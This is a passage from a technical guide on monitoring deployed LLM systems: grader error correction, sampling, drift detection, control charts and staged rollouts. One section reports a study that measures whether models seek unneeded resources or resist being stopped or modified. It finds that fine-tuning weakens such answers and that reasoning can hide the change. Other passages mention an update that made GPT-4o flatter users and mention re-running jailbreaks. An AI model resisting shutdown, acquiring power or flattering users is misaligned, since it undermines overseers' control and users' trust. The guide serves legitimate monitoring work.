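It may be better to drop the grader model and use the human labels to measure the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the grader's corrected estimate is more precise than this direct measurement, given the same number of human labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of all answers fail. At a failure rate of 1%, both must be about 99%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini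 did meet it on an easier set.

Pinterest normally reports its flagged rate uncorrected. It corrects the rate when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. In the example above, two thirds of the flags are false alarms, so under its rule Pinterest would correct the rate, even though the correction is least precise in such cases. Reducing false alarms is more useful than correcting for them, and is also Pinterest's main aim when it revises its grading prompts.

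### Getting more from fewer human labels

One remedy is to have people read every flagged conversation. In the example, the model flags 300 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers would confirm about 100 of them as failures. This removes the false alarms from the estimate. About 11 failures would remain among the 99,700 conversations that the model passed. A random check of 3,000 of these would probably find none, and the rule of three would then show only that fewer than about 100 remain. The operator could then put the failure rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.2%, apart from sampling error.

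For rarer failures, a cheap model can screen a much larger sample. A stronger model and then people can grade what remains. The study of harmful influence on Claude.ai used a similar process. This method assumes that the screen discards few failures, or a known share of them.

**Sampling risky groups more heavily.** Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations concern medicines. The operator grades 10,000 of these and finds 80 failures (0.8%), then grades 100,000 others and finds 2 (0.002%). Simply pooling the samples would give 0.075%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the right answer:

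0.01 × 0.8% + 0.99 × 0.002% ≈ 0.01%

The margin of error is about 33%, compared with 59% for a simple random sample of the same size. The two failures in the ordinary group contribute only a fifth of the estimate but about 70% of its variance, which limits how much the sample size can be reduced. Even with the best division between the groups, a 20% margin would take about 270,000 conversations, compared with 960,000 for a simple random sample.

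Pinterest does something similar with individual items. It selects them with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and divides by that probability when it calculates the rate. At the same labelling cost, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the risk score doesn't have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 63% wider.

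Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. An item with a very low score has a very small chance of selection, so if it is selected and turns out to be a violation, it receives a very large weight. In the same simulation, using the score itself narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

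Grouping and scoring can also be combined. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divided cases into groups and favoured risky cases when sampling within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that erred 1% of the time, estimating the error rate from 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the squared error of using 100 random labels. The gains were smaller on most other tasks, and scoring without grouping worked better on two of them. All the systems were ordinary classifiers, so the size of the gain may differ for LLM systems.

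**Prediction-powered inference.** This method combines many model labels with a few human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = model's rate on a large sample + (human rate − model's rate on a small sample)

Suppose the model flags 5.0% of 100,000 conversations. On a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 52 and people flag 38, including 32 that the model also flagged. The estimated failure rate is 5.0% + (3.8% − 5.2%) = 3.6%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the model's labels by a factor λ, chosen to reduce the variance. Here the best λ is about 0.61, and the estimate becomes 3.7% ± 0.8 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 3.8% ± 1.2 points, and people would have to label about 2,000 conversations to match the combined estimate's precision.

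The model's labels can be biased without biasing the estimate, because the small human-labelled sample measures the bias. But that sample must be drawn at random from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the true failure rate differs between the two samples, as it might if people labelled January's conversations and the model graded June's. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's biology test shows that these can change when the model being tested changes. In that test, prediction-powered estimates with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

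Most versions of the method also assume that the operator fixes its sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If reviewers choose what to read next based on what they have just found, the operator needs a version designed for that.

The method helps little when failures are very rare. The saving in human labels equals the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's labels, which is 50% in the example. With a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, and a true failure rate of 0.11%, the saving is only 30%. If the 1,000 conversations contain no failures and the model flags none of them, the simple formula returns the model's own rate, uncorrected.

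The model's accuracy may also vary between kinds of conversation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the model predicts people's ratings well and more where it does not. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question. Based on the arithmetic, no single ratio seems likely to suit every failure.

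Whichever method it uses, the operator should follow Fiedler's recommendations to publish the grader's error rates next to the estimate, say whether it has corrected the estimate, and say which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. More human labels will not always settle a doubtful result. At Pinterest, ambiguous rules and changes in the mix of content often moved the daily figure more than sampling error did.

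### OpenAI's mental-health measurements

Such estimates are hard to interpret because a small percentage of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

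These figures include everyone whom ChatGPT answered well, so they are not failure rates. OpenAI reported only a relative change in failures. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% compared with the August version. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many bad replies remained. Williams and colleagues later gave a rate of unsafe self-harm answers for GPT-5.2, but it can't replace the missing figure because it concerns a newer model and may use a different standard.

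The announcement gives no uncertainty intervals and no error rates for the detector, though OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of such conversations means tolerating some false positives. If the 0.07% is the flagged rate, uncorrected for detector errors, the true rate could be lower or higher. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, it would be near 0.02%, or about 180,000 people. With no false alarms and half the cases missed, it would be 0.14%. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially.

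Human labels were uncertain too. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If every reply had one right label and the clinicians erred independently, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 91% to 95% of the time. Pinterest uses such majorities to check its grader. But some disagreements probably reflect different views of good care. Voting cannot settle those, so the operator has to decide what its criteria should be.

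OpenAI also ran offline evaluations, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations each for mental health and for self-harm. The scores changed by very different amounts from the rates in traffic:

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Compliance on the hard test, old to new GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant replies, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
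| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance consist of cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of such conversations in real use.

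Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. If two models each fail 1% of conversations, but different ones, the first will score close to zero on a test made up only of its own failures and the second will score about 99%, although they are equally good. The effect was smaller in OpenAI's tests, because conversations that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the next, but the selection still favours the newer model.

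The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of hard and easy conversations. Suppose 3% of the relevant conversations in traffic are as hard as the test and the update cuts their failure rate from 73% to 8%, while the failure rate for the other 97% falls from 4% to 2%. The overall failure rate then falls from 6.1% to 2.2%, a 64% reduction. This example is invented, but it shows that a 65% fall in the failure rate on live traffic and a rise in the test score from 27% to 92% can both be correct.

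The hard test and the traffic measurement also cover different parts of the system. OpenAI attributes the fall in bad replies about self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, but later says that it runs its hard tests without system-level safeguards. The hard test is good for comparing models on cases that matter, because a thousand conversations yield plenty of failures, but only the traffic measurement can show how often users receive a bad reply.

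Later figures don't continue the series. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and announced tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports scores for voice models on difficult prompts. The larger new model scored 0.90 on mental health, the same as its predecessor, while the self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96 and the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier voice models had handled them badly, so the scores aren't comparable with the 92% from 2025.

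### Analysing conversations without reading them

An operator may not want its staff to read users' conversations, or may have promised that they won't. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, now called Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic built to analyse conversations without staff reading them. A model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details, and another check removes any summary that still contains them. Analysts see only the summaries and counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

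Clio recovered the topic mix with 94% accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. That figure does not apply to judgements about a model's behaviour, which the 2024 study did not validate. Anthropic advises against using Clio's groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups and a group's title tends to describe its most worrying conversations. It recommends using fixed categories to measure rates and the open-ended groups to discover what each category contains. An operator could use Clio to find an unanticipated kind of failure, then write criteria for that failure and measure its rate separately.

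The privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of such a system that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make it reveal private details about another user. Anthropic considers this possible but extremely difficult against the live system, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any user in the summaries Anthropic released in 2026. Protecting privacy also reduces accuracy, because a grader's mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can compare its labels with the conversations.

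Some conversations never enter the analysis. The 2026 studies covered no Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Suppose an operator excludes 30% of its traffic and measures a failure rate of 0.10% in the rest. If the excluded traffic fails at three times that rate, the overall rate is 0.16%. A larger sample of the included traffic would narrow the interval around 0.10% but would not correct for the exclusion.

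The direction of the error is hard to guess. Business customers may use the system mainly for coding and automated work, so they would see fewer emotional conversations and more faulty tool calls. People who opt out may do so because they discuss sensitive matters. The operator should at least report what share of traffic it excludes and limit its claim to the rest. A business customer can fill part of the gap by using the provider's criteria to grade a random sample of its own conversations and sending back only the counts.

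## Detecting that behaviour has changed

Suppose the measured failure rate was 0.10% in March and 0.14% in April. The operator needs to know whether the difference is due to chance and, if not, whether the system changed or people began to use it differently. The operator can re-run a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and track the failure rate on live traffic. The fixed set shows changes in the system, because the prompts stay the same. The live failure rate also changes when the users, topics or conversation lengths change.

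### Reading fixed prompts and live rates together

| Fixed prompts | Live rate | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The system: its model, system prompt, guardrails and tools |
| Same | Changed | The traffic, or a part of the system that the prompts don't exercise |
| Changed | Same | A system change that affects requests users rarely make, or one too small for the live sample to show |
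| Same | Same | No large change in anything that either instrument covers |

In the second case, the operator can split the live rate by topic to see how much of the change comes from a shift in the mix of topics. It should also check the grader, which may be a rented model that has changed. Grading the same stored conversations each month would show whether it has.

The right answer to a fixed prompt can change over time. If one of the shop's prompts asks about returning a kettle bought on 3 March, the answer depends on the current date, so the test has to keep that date fixed too. The shop could also run the set twice, once with a frozen copy of its policies and orders and once with the live ones. If only the live results change, the cause is probably in the data or the tools.

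A fault that affects only some servers is harder to notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. With a similar fault, about 32 prompts in a single run of 200 would reach the faulty servers. If a tenth of those answers went wrong as a result, the run would contain only about three extra failures.

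### Disagreement between versions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of change between version *t* of a system and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome version *t* produces, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorising an action. The operator estimates *D* as the share of its fixed prompts on which the two versions produce different outcomes. A high value doesn't mean the new version is worse, since some outcomes may have improved. *D* also doesn't count cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both count as answering, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well.

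To interpret *D*, the operator needs to know how often one version's answers change when it is run twice on the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions changed between the March and June 2023 versions. When each version was run twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the versions.

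Comparing the wording of replies would not work nearly as well, because rewording is common and often harmless. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent two small models each prompt 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

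The effect of randomness is easy to calculate for a prompt with two possible outcomes. If the old version escalates the prompt with probability *p*, two of its runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the new version escalates it with probability *q*, the two versions disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average self-disagreement of the two versions from this leaves (*p* − *q*)².

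This square makes *D* insensitive to small changes spread over many prompts. If every prompt goes from a 10% chance of escalation to 20%, the versions disagree 26% of the time and their average self-disagreement is 25%, so *D* is only one percentage point although the escalation rate has doubled. If 5% of prompts switch from never escalating to always escalating, *D* rises by five percentage points. An operator should therefore track the rate of each outcome as well as *D*.

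Rates alone can also miss a change in behaviour, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs for that exam, so some of those changes may be random variation between runs.

Running each prompt many times gives a more detailed comparison. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) estimates the share of runs that end in each outcome and compares two sets of shares by their total variation distance, ½Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no outcome in common. This comparison also needs a baseline from repeat runs. If an unchanged system escalates a prompt half the time, chance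 alone will make two batches of 20 runs differ by about 0.13 on average.

### A drift test with a stated precision

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) is the most careful attempt to establish such a baseline. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another model wrote six versions of each question. Kaplan also included 35 clearly harmful requests from a public benchmark. Every model tested answered everything twice, and Llama 3.3 70B classified the answers as aligned or not aligned. Kaplan calculated the error bars using each question, rather than each version, as the unit.

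Kaplan first compared the two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the measured difference on the self-interest questions was typically about three percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored replies, so most of the noise came from the tested models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the grader would.

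The smallest change that such a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. For the two main sets of questions, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, because that set was small and had no paraphrases. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

To create real changes in behaviour, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The table shows the change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

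| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model whose training data was 75% harmful would have passed the test with reasoning on, but it gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in this model. An operator that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that its earlier tests missed. It should run its fixed prompts with the settings its users get and repeat them whenever those settings change.

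Kaplan didn't test any provider updates, and larger models may behave differently. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to three points between server instances. An operator that rents its model can't choose the server, so it should spread its repeat runs over several days. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. But Fiedler's comparison of two models' biology answers showed that these biases can differ between models, and repeat runs of one model can't reveal this.

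### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Researchers began to track ChatGPT within months of its launch. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a dataset of its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, collected daily and monthly. A comparison of model versions by Chen and colleagues became better known, partly because it found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% in the June version. Half of the 1,000 numbers tested were prime, and the June version called almost all 1,000 composite, so much of the fall came from a change in its default answer.

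Their programming test is more useful to an operator. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the answers were correct, up from 52%. If an operator's software expected bare code, the update would have broken its product even though the model's code had improved.

OpenAI offered those two versions under separate dates, so customers could know that they differed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change while the name stays the same. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a trusting user who, for example, believed in a conspiracy or showed signs of mania. A grader model scored negative behaviour,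 such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help.

In mid-August 2025, negative behaviour outweighed positive by about ten to one. By early October, the balance had reversed. Scores for GPT-4o stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the grader or the simulated user caused the reversal. This was not a planned repeat, because the August results came from an earlier benchmark, cut down to the same 14 opening prompts. The exact ratios are uncertain with so few conversations, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

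Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. An operator should therefore send its fixed prompts through the whole system its users interact with.

Much cheaper tests can show that something has changed, but not what. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months, requesting one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared each day's average probabilities with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all were on endpoints serving models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

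No provider confirmed any of the changes. At least one was probably trivial, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The method also works only where the provider returns probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids this restriction by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers sent up to five of these prompts, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

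### Control charts and cumulative sums

The usual tool for monitoring live rates is a control chart, which plots each period's result against limits based on normal variation. Suppose an operator grades 1,000 random requests a day and one in 1,000 normally fails. It expects one failure a day, with a standard deviation of about one. If it sets the upper limit three standard deviations above normal, at four, then five or more failures in a day trigger an alarm.

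On a normal day, the chance of a false alarm is 0.37%, or about one every 273 days. If the failure rate doubles to two per 1,000, the daily chance of an alarm rises only to 5.3%, so the alarm takes 19 days on average to go off.

Pooling the days helps. After *t* days at the doubled rate, the operator expects *t* extra failures, while the standard deviation of a normal total is √*t*. The expected excess reaches three standard deviations when *t* = 3√*t*, which gives nine days. By then the operator expects 18 failures instead of 9, and the standard deviation is 3. For *n* graded requests a day, a normal rate *r*₀ and a new rate *r*₁, the general formula is

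*t* = 9*r*₀ / (*n*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)²)

Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 failures per 1,000 would take 900 days. The nine-day estimate is also optimistic, because the actual excess will be below its expected value about half the time. A 90% chance of crossing the limit would take about 23 days rather than nine.

This calculation also assumes that the operator knows when the change began. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, removes that assumption:

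*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures on day *t*, and *k* is a value between the normal daily failure rate and the higher rate the operator wants to detect. Subtracting *k* each day keeps bringing the sum back to zero at the normal rate, but at the higher rate the sum tends to climb until it reaches an alarm level *h*.

Suppose that *k* = 1.5, *h* = 5 and the daily failure counts over a week are 1, 2, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2. The sum goes 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 5, which triggers an alarm on the seventh day, although no single day had five failures. The table gives the average number of days until an alarm, assuming that failures are independent and the sum starts at zero.

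| Failures per 1,000 | Daily limit of five | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 (false alarm) | 273 | 274 |
| Rises to 2 | 19 | 9 |
| Rises to 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

For the same number of false alarms, the CUSUM detects a doubling in half the time the simple limit takes, but the simple limit is just as good for a large jump. Many operators could run both.

Real failures are rarely independent. One user may cause several, and weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, so counts vary more than these calculations assume and false alarms are more common. The operator can count affected users instead of messages and compare each day with the same day in previous weeks. It can then run the chart on past months with no known problem and raise the alarm threshold if there are too many alarms.

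### Tests that stay valid when checked every day

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. If the operator repeats it daily as the data grows, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests and about 37% after 100.

A sequential test allows for checking the data repeatedly. It starts with *M* = 1 and each day multiplies *M* by the probability of that day's number of failures at the feared rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate. If the feared rate averages two failures a day and the normal rate averages one, this factor is 2ˣ/e, where *x* is the day's number of failures. A day with no failures multiplies *M* by 0.37, and a day with three multiplies it by 2.94.

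While the normal rate holds, the factor averages exactly 1, so by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of *M* ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the rate doubles on the first day, *M* reaches 20 after about nine days on average.

This works well from a known date, such as the day of an update, but badly for a change that comes much later, because *M* shrinks while the rate is normal. After 100 normal days, *M* would typically take about 80 days at the doubled rate just to return to 1.

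The CUSUM is closely related. The logarithm of the daily factor is proportional to *x* − 1.44, so a CUSUM with *k* = 1.44 adds up the same evidence but resets to zero whenever the total goes negative. Resetting keeps it ready to detect a change at any time, but it also removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, and some will eventually occur.

### Watching many groups at once

An operator with 20 groups of users and five kinds of failure has 100 charts. If each gives a false alarm every 274 days, the operator gets one about every three days, and staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

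To return to one false alarm every 274 days across all charts, each chart can give only one about every 75 years. For the CUSUM above, this requires raising the alarm level from 5 to about 11, which increases the average time to detect a doubling from 9 days to about 21.

This assumes 1,000 graded requests a day in each group. If the operator instead divides 1,000 requests a day among the 20 groups, each gets 50, and the formula gives 180 days to detect a doubling, even before adjusting for the number of charts.

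Watching only the overall rate can delay detection further. If failures double in one of 20 equal groups, the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.05 per 1,000, and the formula gives 3,600 days to detect the change. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour stayed within the noise, although aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

A reasonable compromise is to choose a few charts in advance, for the most serious failures and the groups most at risk, and send staff immediate alerts only from those. When any other chart triggers an alarm, the operator can grade a fresh sample from that group before acting. The old sample won't do because it includes the unusual count that triggered the alarm.

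### What a small operator can still detect

Detection time depends on how many failures the operator expects to see, so low traffic matters less for common failures. Suppose the shop has 50 conversations a day and grades them all. A failure that affects 2% of them occurs about once a day, and the shop can detect a doubling in about nine days, as in the example above. For a failure that affects one in 1,000 conversations, the shop would need 180 days.

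The shop can therefore watch more common events that may accompany failures, such as hand-overs to staff, tool errors and repeated questions. For common events, the *r*₀ at the top of the formula becomes *r*₀(1 − *r*₀). If hand-overs rise from 20% of conversations to 30%, then at 50 conversations a day the expected excess reaches three standard deviations in about three days. Hand-overs may rise only because customers have harder problems, so the shop would still have to read some of the handed-over conversations.

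Fixed prompts help a small operator most, because they don't depend on traffic. Suppose the shop has 200 prompts, and repeat runs of the unchanged system usually differ on four. If an update breaks ten others, about 14 will differ, well outside the normal range. The shop can also use many of the prompts to test for costly mistakes, such as refunds above the limit, that might come up only a few times a month in real conversations.

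The API tests are also cheap. At the prices in the two studies, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint for the method that reads probabilities and $0.52 for the method that uses near-ties. The shop could run one of these tests continuously and re-run its 200 prompts whenever the test raises an alarm. It should still run the prompts on a schedule as well, because the API tests would not detect a change to the shop's own documents or tools.

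Charts can't show whether the rate of a very rare failure has changed. If the assistant discloses one customer's address in a year, the expected number per year could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so a second case the following year would be almost no evidence of a change. The shop has to investigate each case using its logs.

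## Testing an update before it reaches every user

In March and April 2026, three changes to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made it worse for some users. Each had passed the company's checks before release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

### Three changes that passed their tests

| Change | In service | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
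| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn |
| New system-prompt limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown that, at medium effort, the models scored slightly lower but were much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted the lower scores because long reasoning could make the program look frozen, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Many would have preferred slower, better answers, though most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more visible.

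The second change introduced a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it made each edit. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug discarded all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

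The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If two versions each attempt 500 tasks once and succeed on about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points. Running more evaluations also raises the odds that one will show a drop by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its test, so the 3% figure is uncertain, but removing two sentences from a prompt has little downside.

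The first two changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. The audit supports the users' complaints but doesn't separate the causes. InfoQ also reports one user's claim that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. An operator can check such a claim if it logs the prompts it sends.

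Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and limit changes meant for one model to that model. It will also roll out changes that might make the model less capable gradually, with a soak period (a wait to see whether problems appear before the release goes further).

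The broader evaluations might have caught the third change. Catching the second required a test that resumes an idle session, or a reviewer who could see all the relevant code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the necessary code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### From the regression set to rollback

Operators can put an update through a series of checks, starting with those that expose no users.

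A **regression set** is a fixed set of prompts that the operator runs on the old and new versions. It should include past failures and tasks that the old version does well. A set of only the old version's failures would favour the new version, as happened with OpenAI's hard mental-health tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes re-running jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. The set should also cover awkward states, such as a conversation that began before the update or one that a customer resumes the next day.

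In a **replay** test, the new version answers a sample of past conversations, which can reveal problems nobody thought to put in the regression set. The operator must make sure replaying a refund request doesn't issue another refund.

The new version now goes to a small share of users in an A/B test. Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of conversations and the new one in 0.2%. In 10,000 graded conversations, the new version would fail about 20 times and the old one about 10. If the operator stops the release at 17 or more failures, it will stop this update 78% of the time. It will also stop an update that fails only as often as the old version 2.7% of the time.

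A service with a million conversations a day would get those 10,000 conversations from a 1% release in one day, with about ten extra failures. A full release would cause about 1,000 extra failures in the same day. The shop with 50 conversations a day would need more than six months, even if every customer got the new version. It can use a small release to look for common failures, but it has to rely on the regression set and replay for rarer ones.

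The operator should assign each user to one version so that no conversation mixes the two. It should also grade conversations rather than rely only on users' approval, because OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update looked favourable even though the update made the model flatter users.

**Gradual rollout.** If the small release goes well, the operator might move to 10% of users, then 50%, then everyone. A new failure that affects one conversation in a million has a 1% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 conversations. At 500,000 conversations a day, the chance is 39% each day. Each stage should also last long enough to reveal problems that take time to appear, such as those in sessions that users leave and resume.

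AI companies often stage releases by type of customer. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra first had a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI then released it to a limited set of organisations, and after that to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over several days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Staging limits the damage from a bad release, but partners may use a model quite differently from the public, so their failure rate is a poor predictor of the public's.

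**Rollback** returns users to the old version. The operator should store the model version, system prompt, tool definitions and guardrail settings together, because restoring only some of them creates an untested combination. Rollback doesn't recover refunds or emails that the new version has already sent. The new version's replies also remain in open conversations, and anything it saved to memory stays until the operator removes it.

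### Contracts and gates for a rented model

A provider can test its update thoroughly and still break an operator's product, because the provider doesn't know what that product needs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the operator set its own conditions for accepting an update.

The conditions form a production contract, a list of measurable requirements such as "every JSON output must be valid". (JSON is a common format for passing data between programs.) The operator groups its test prompts by risk and scores each group separately, so that better results in one cannot hide a failure in another. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds the update for review if any score falls short. For an assistant that writes server code, Chishti and colleagues suggest these gates:

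| Risk category | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Complex code with database queries | Run the code on test cases | More than 95% pass, plus some mandatory tests |
| Structured output | Check the JSON format | 100% valid |
| Security | Run a standard security audit | No violations |

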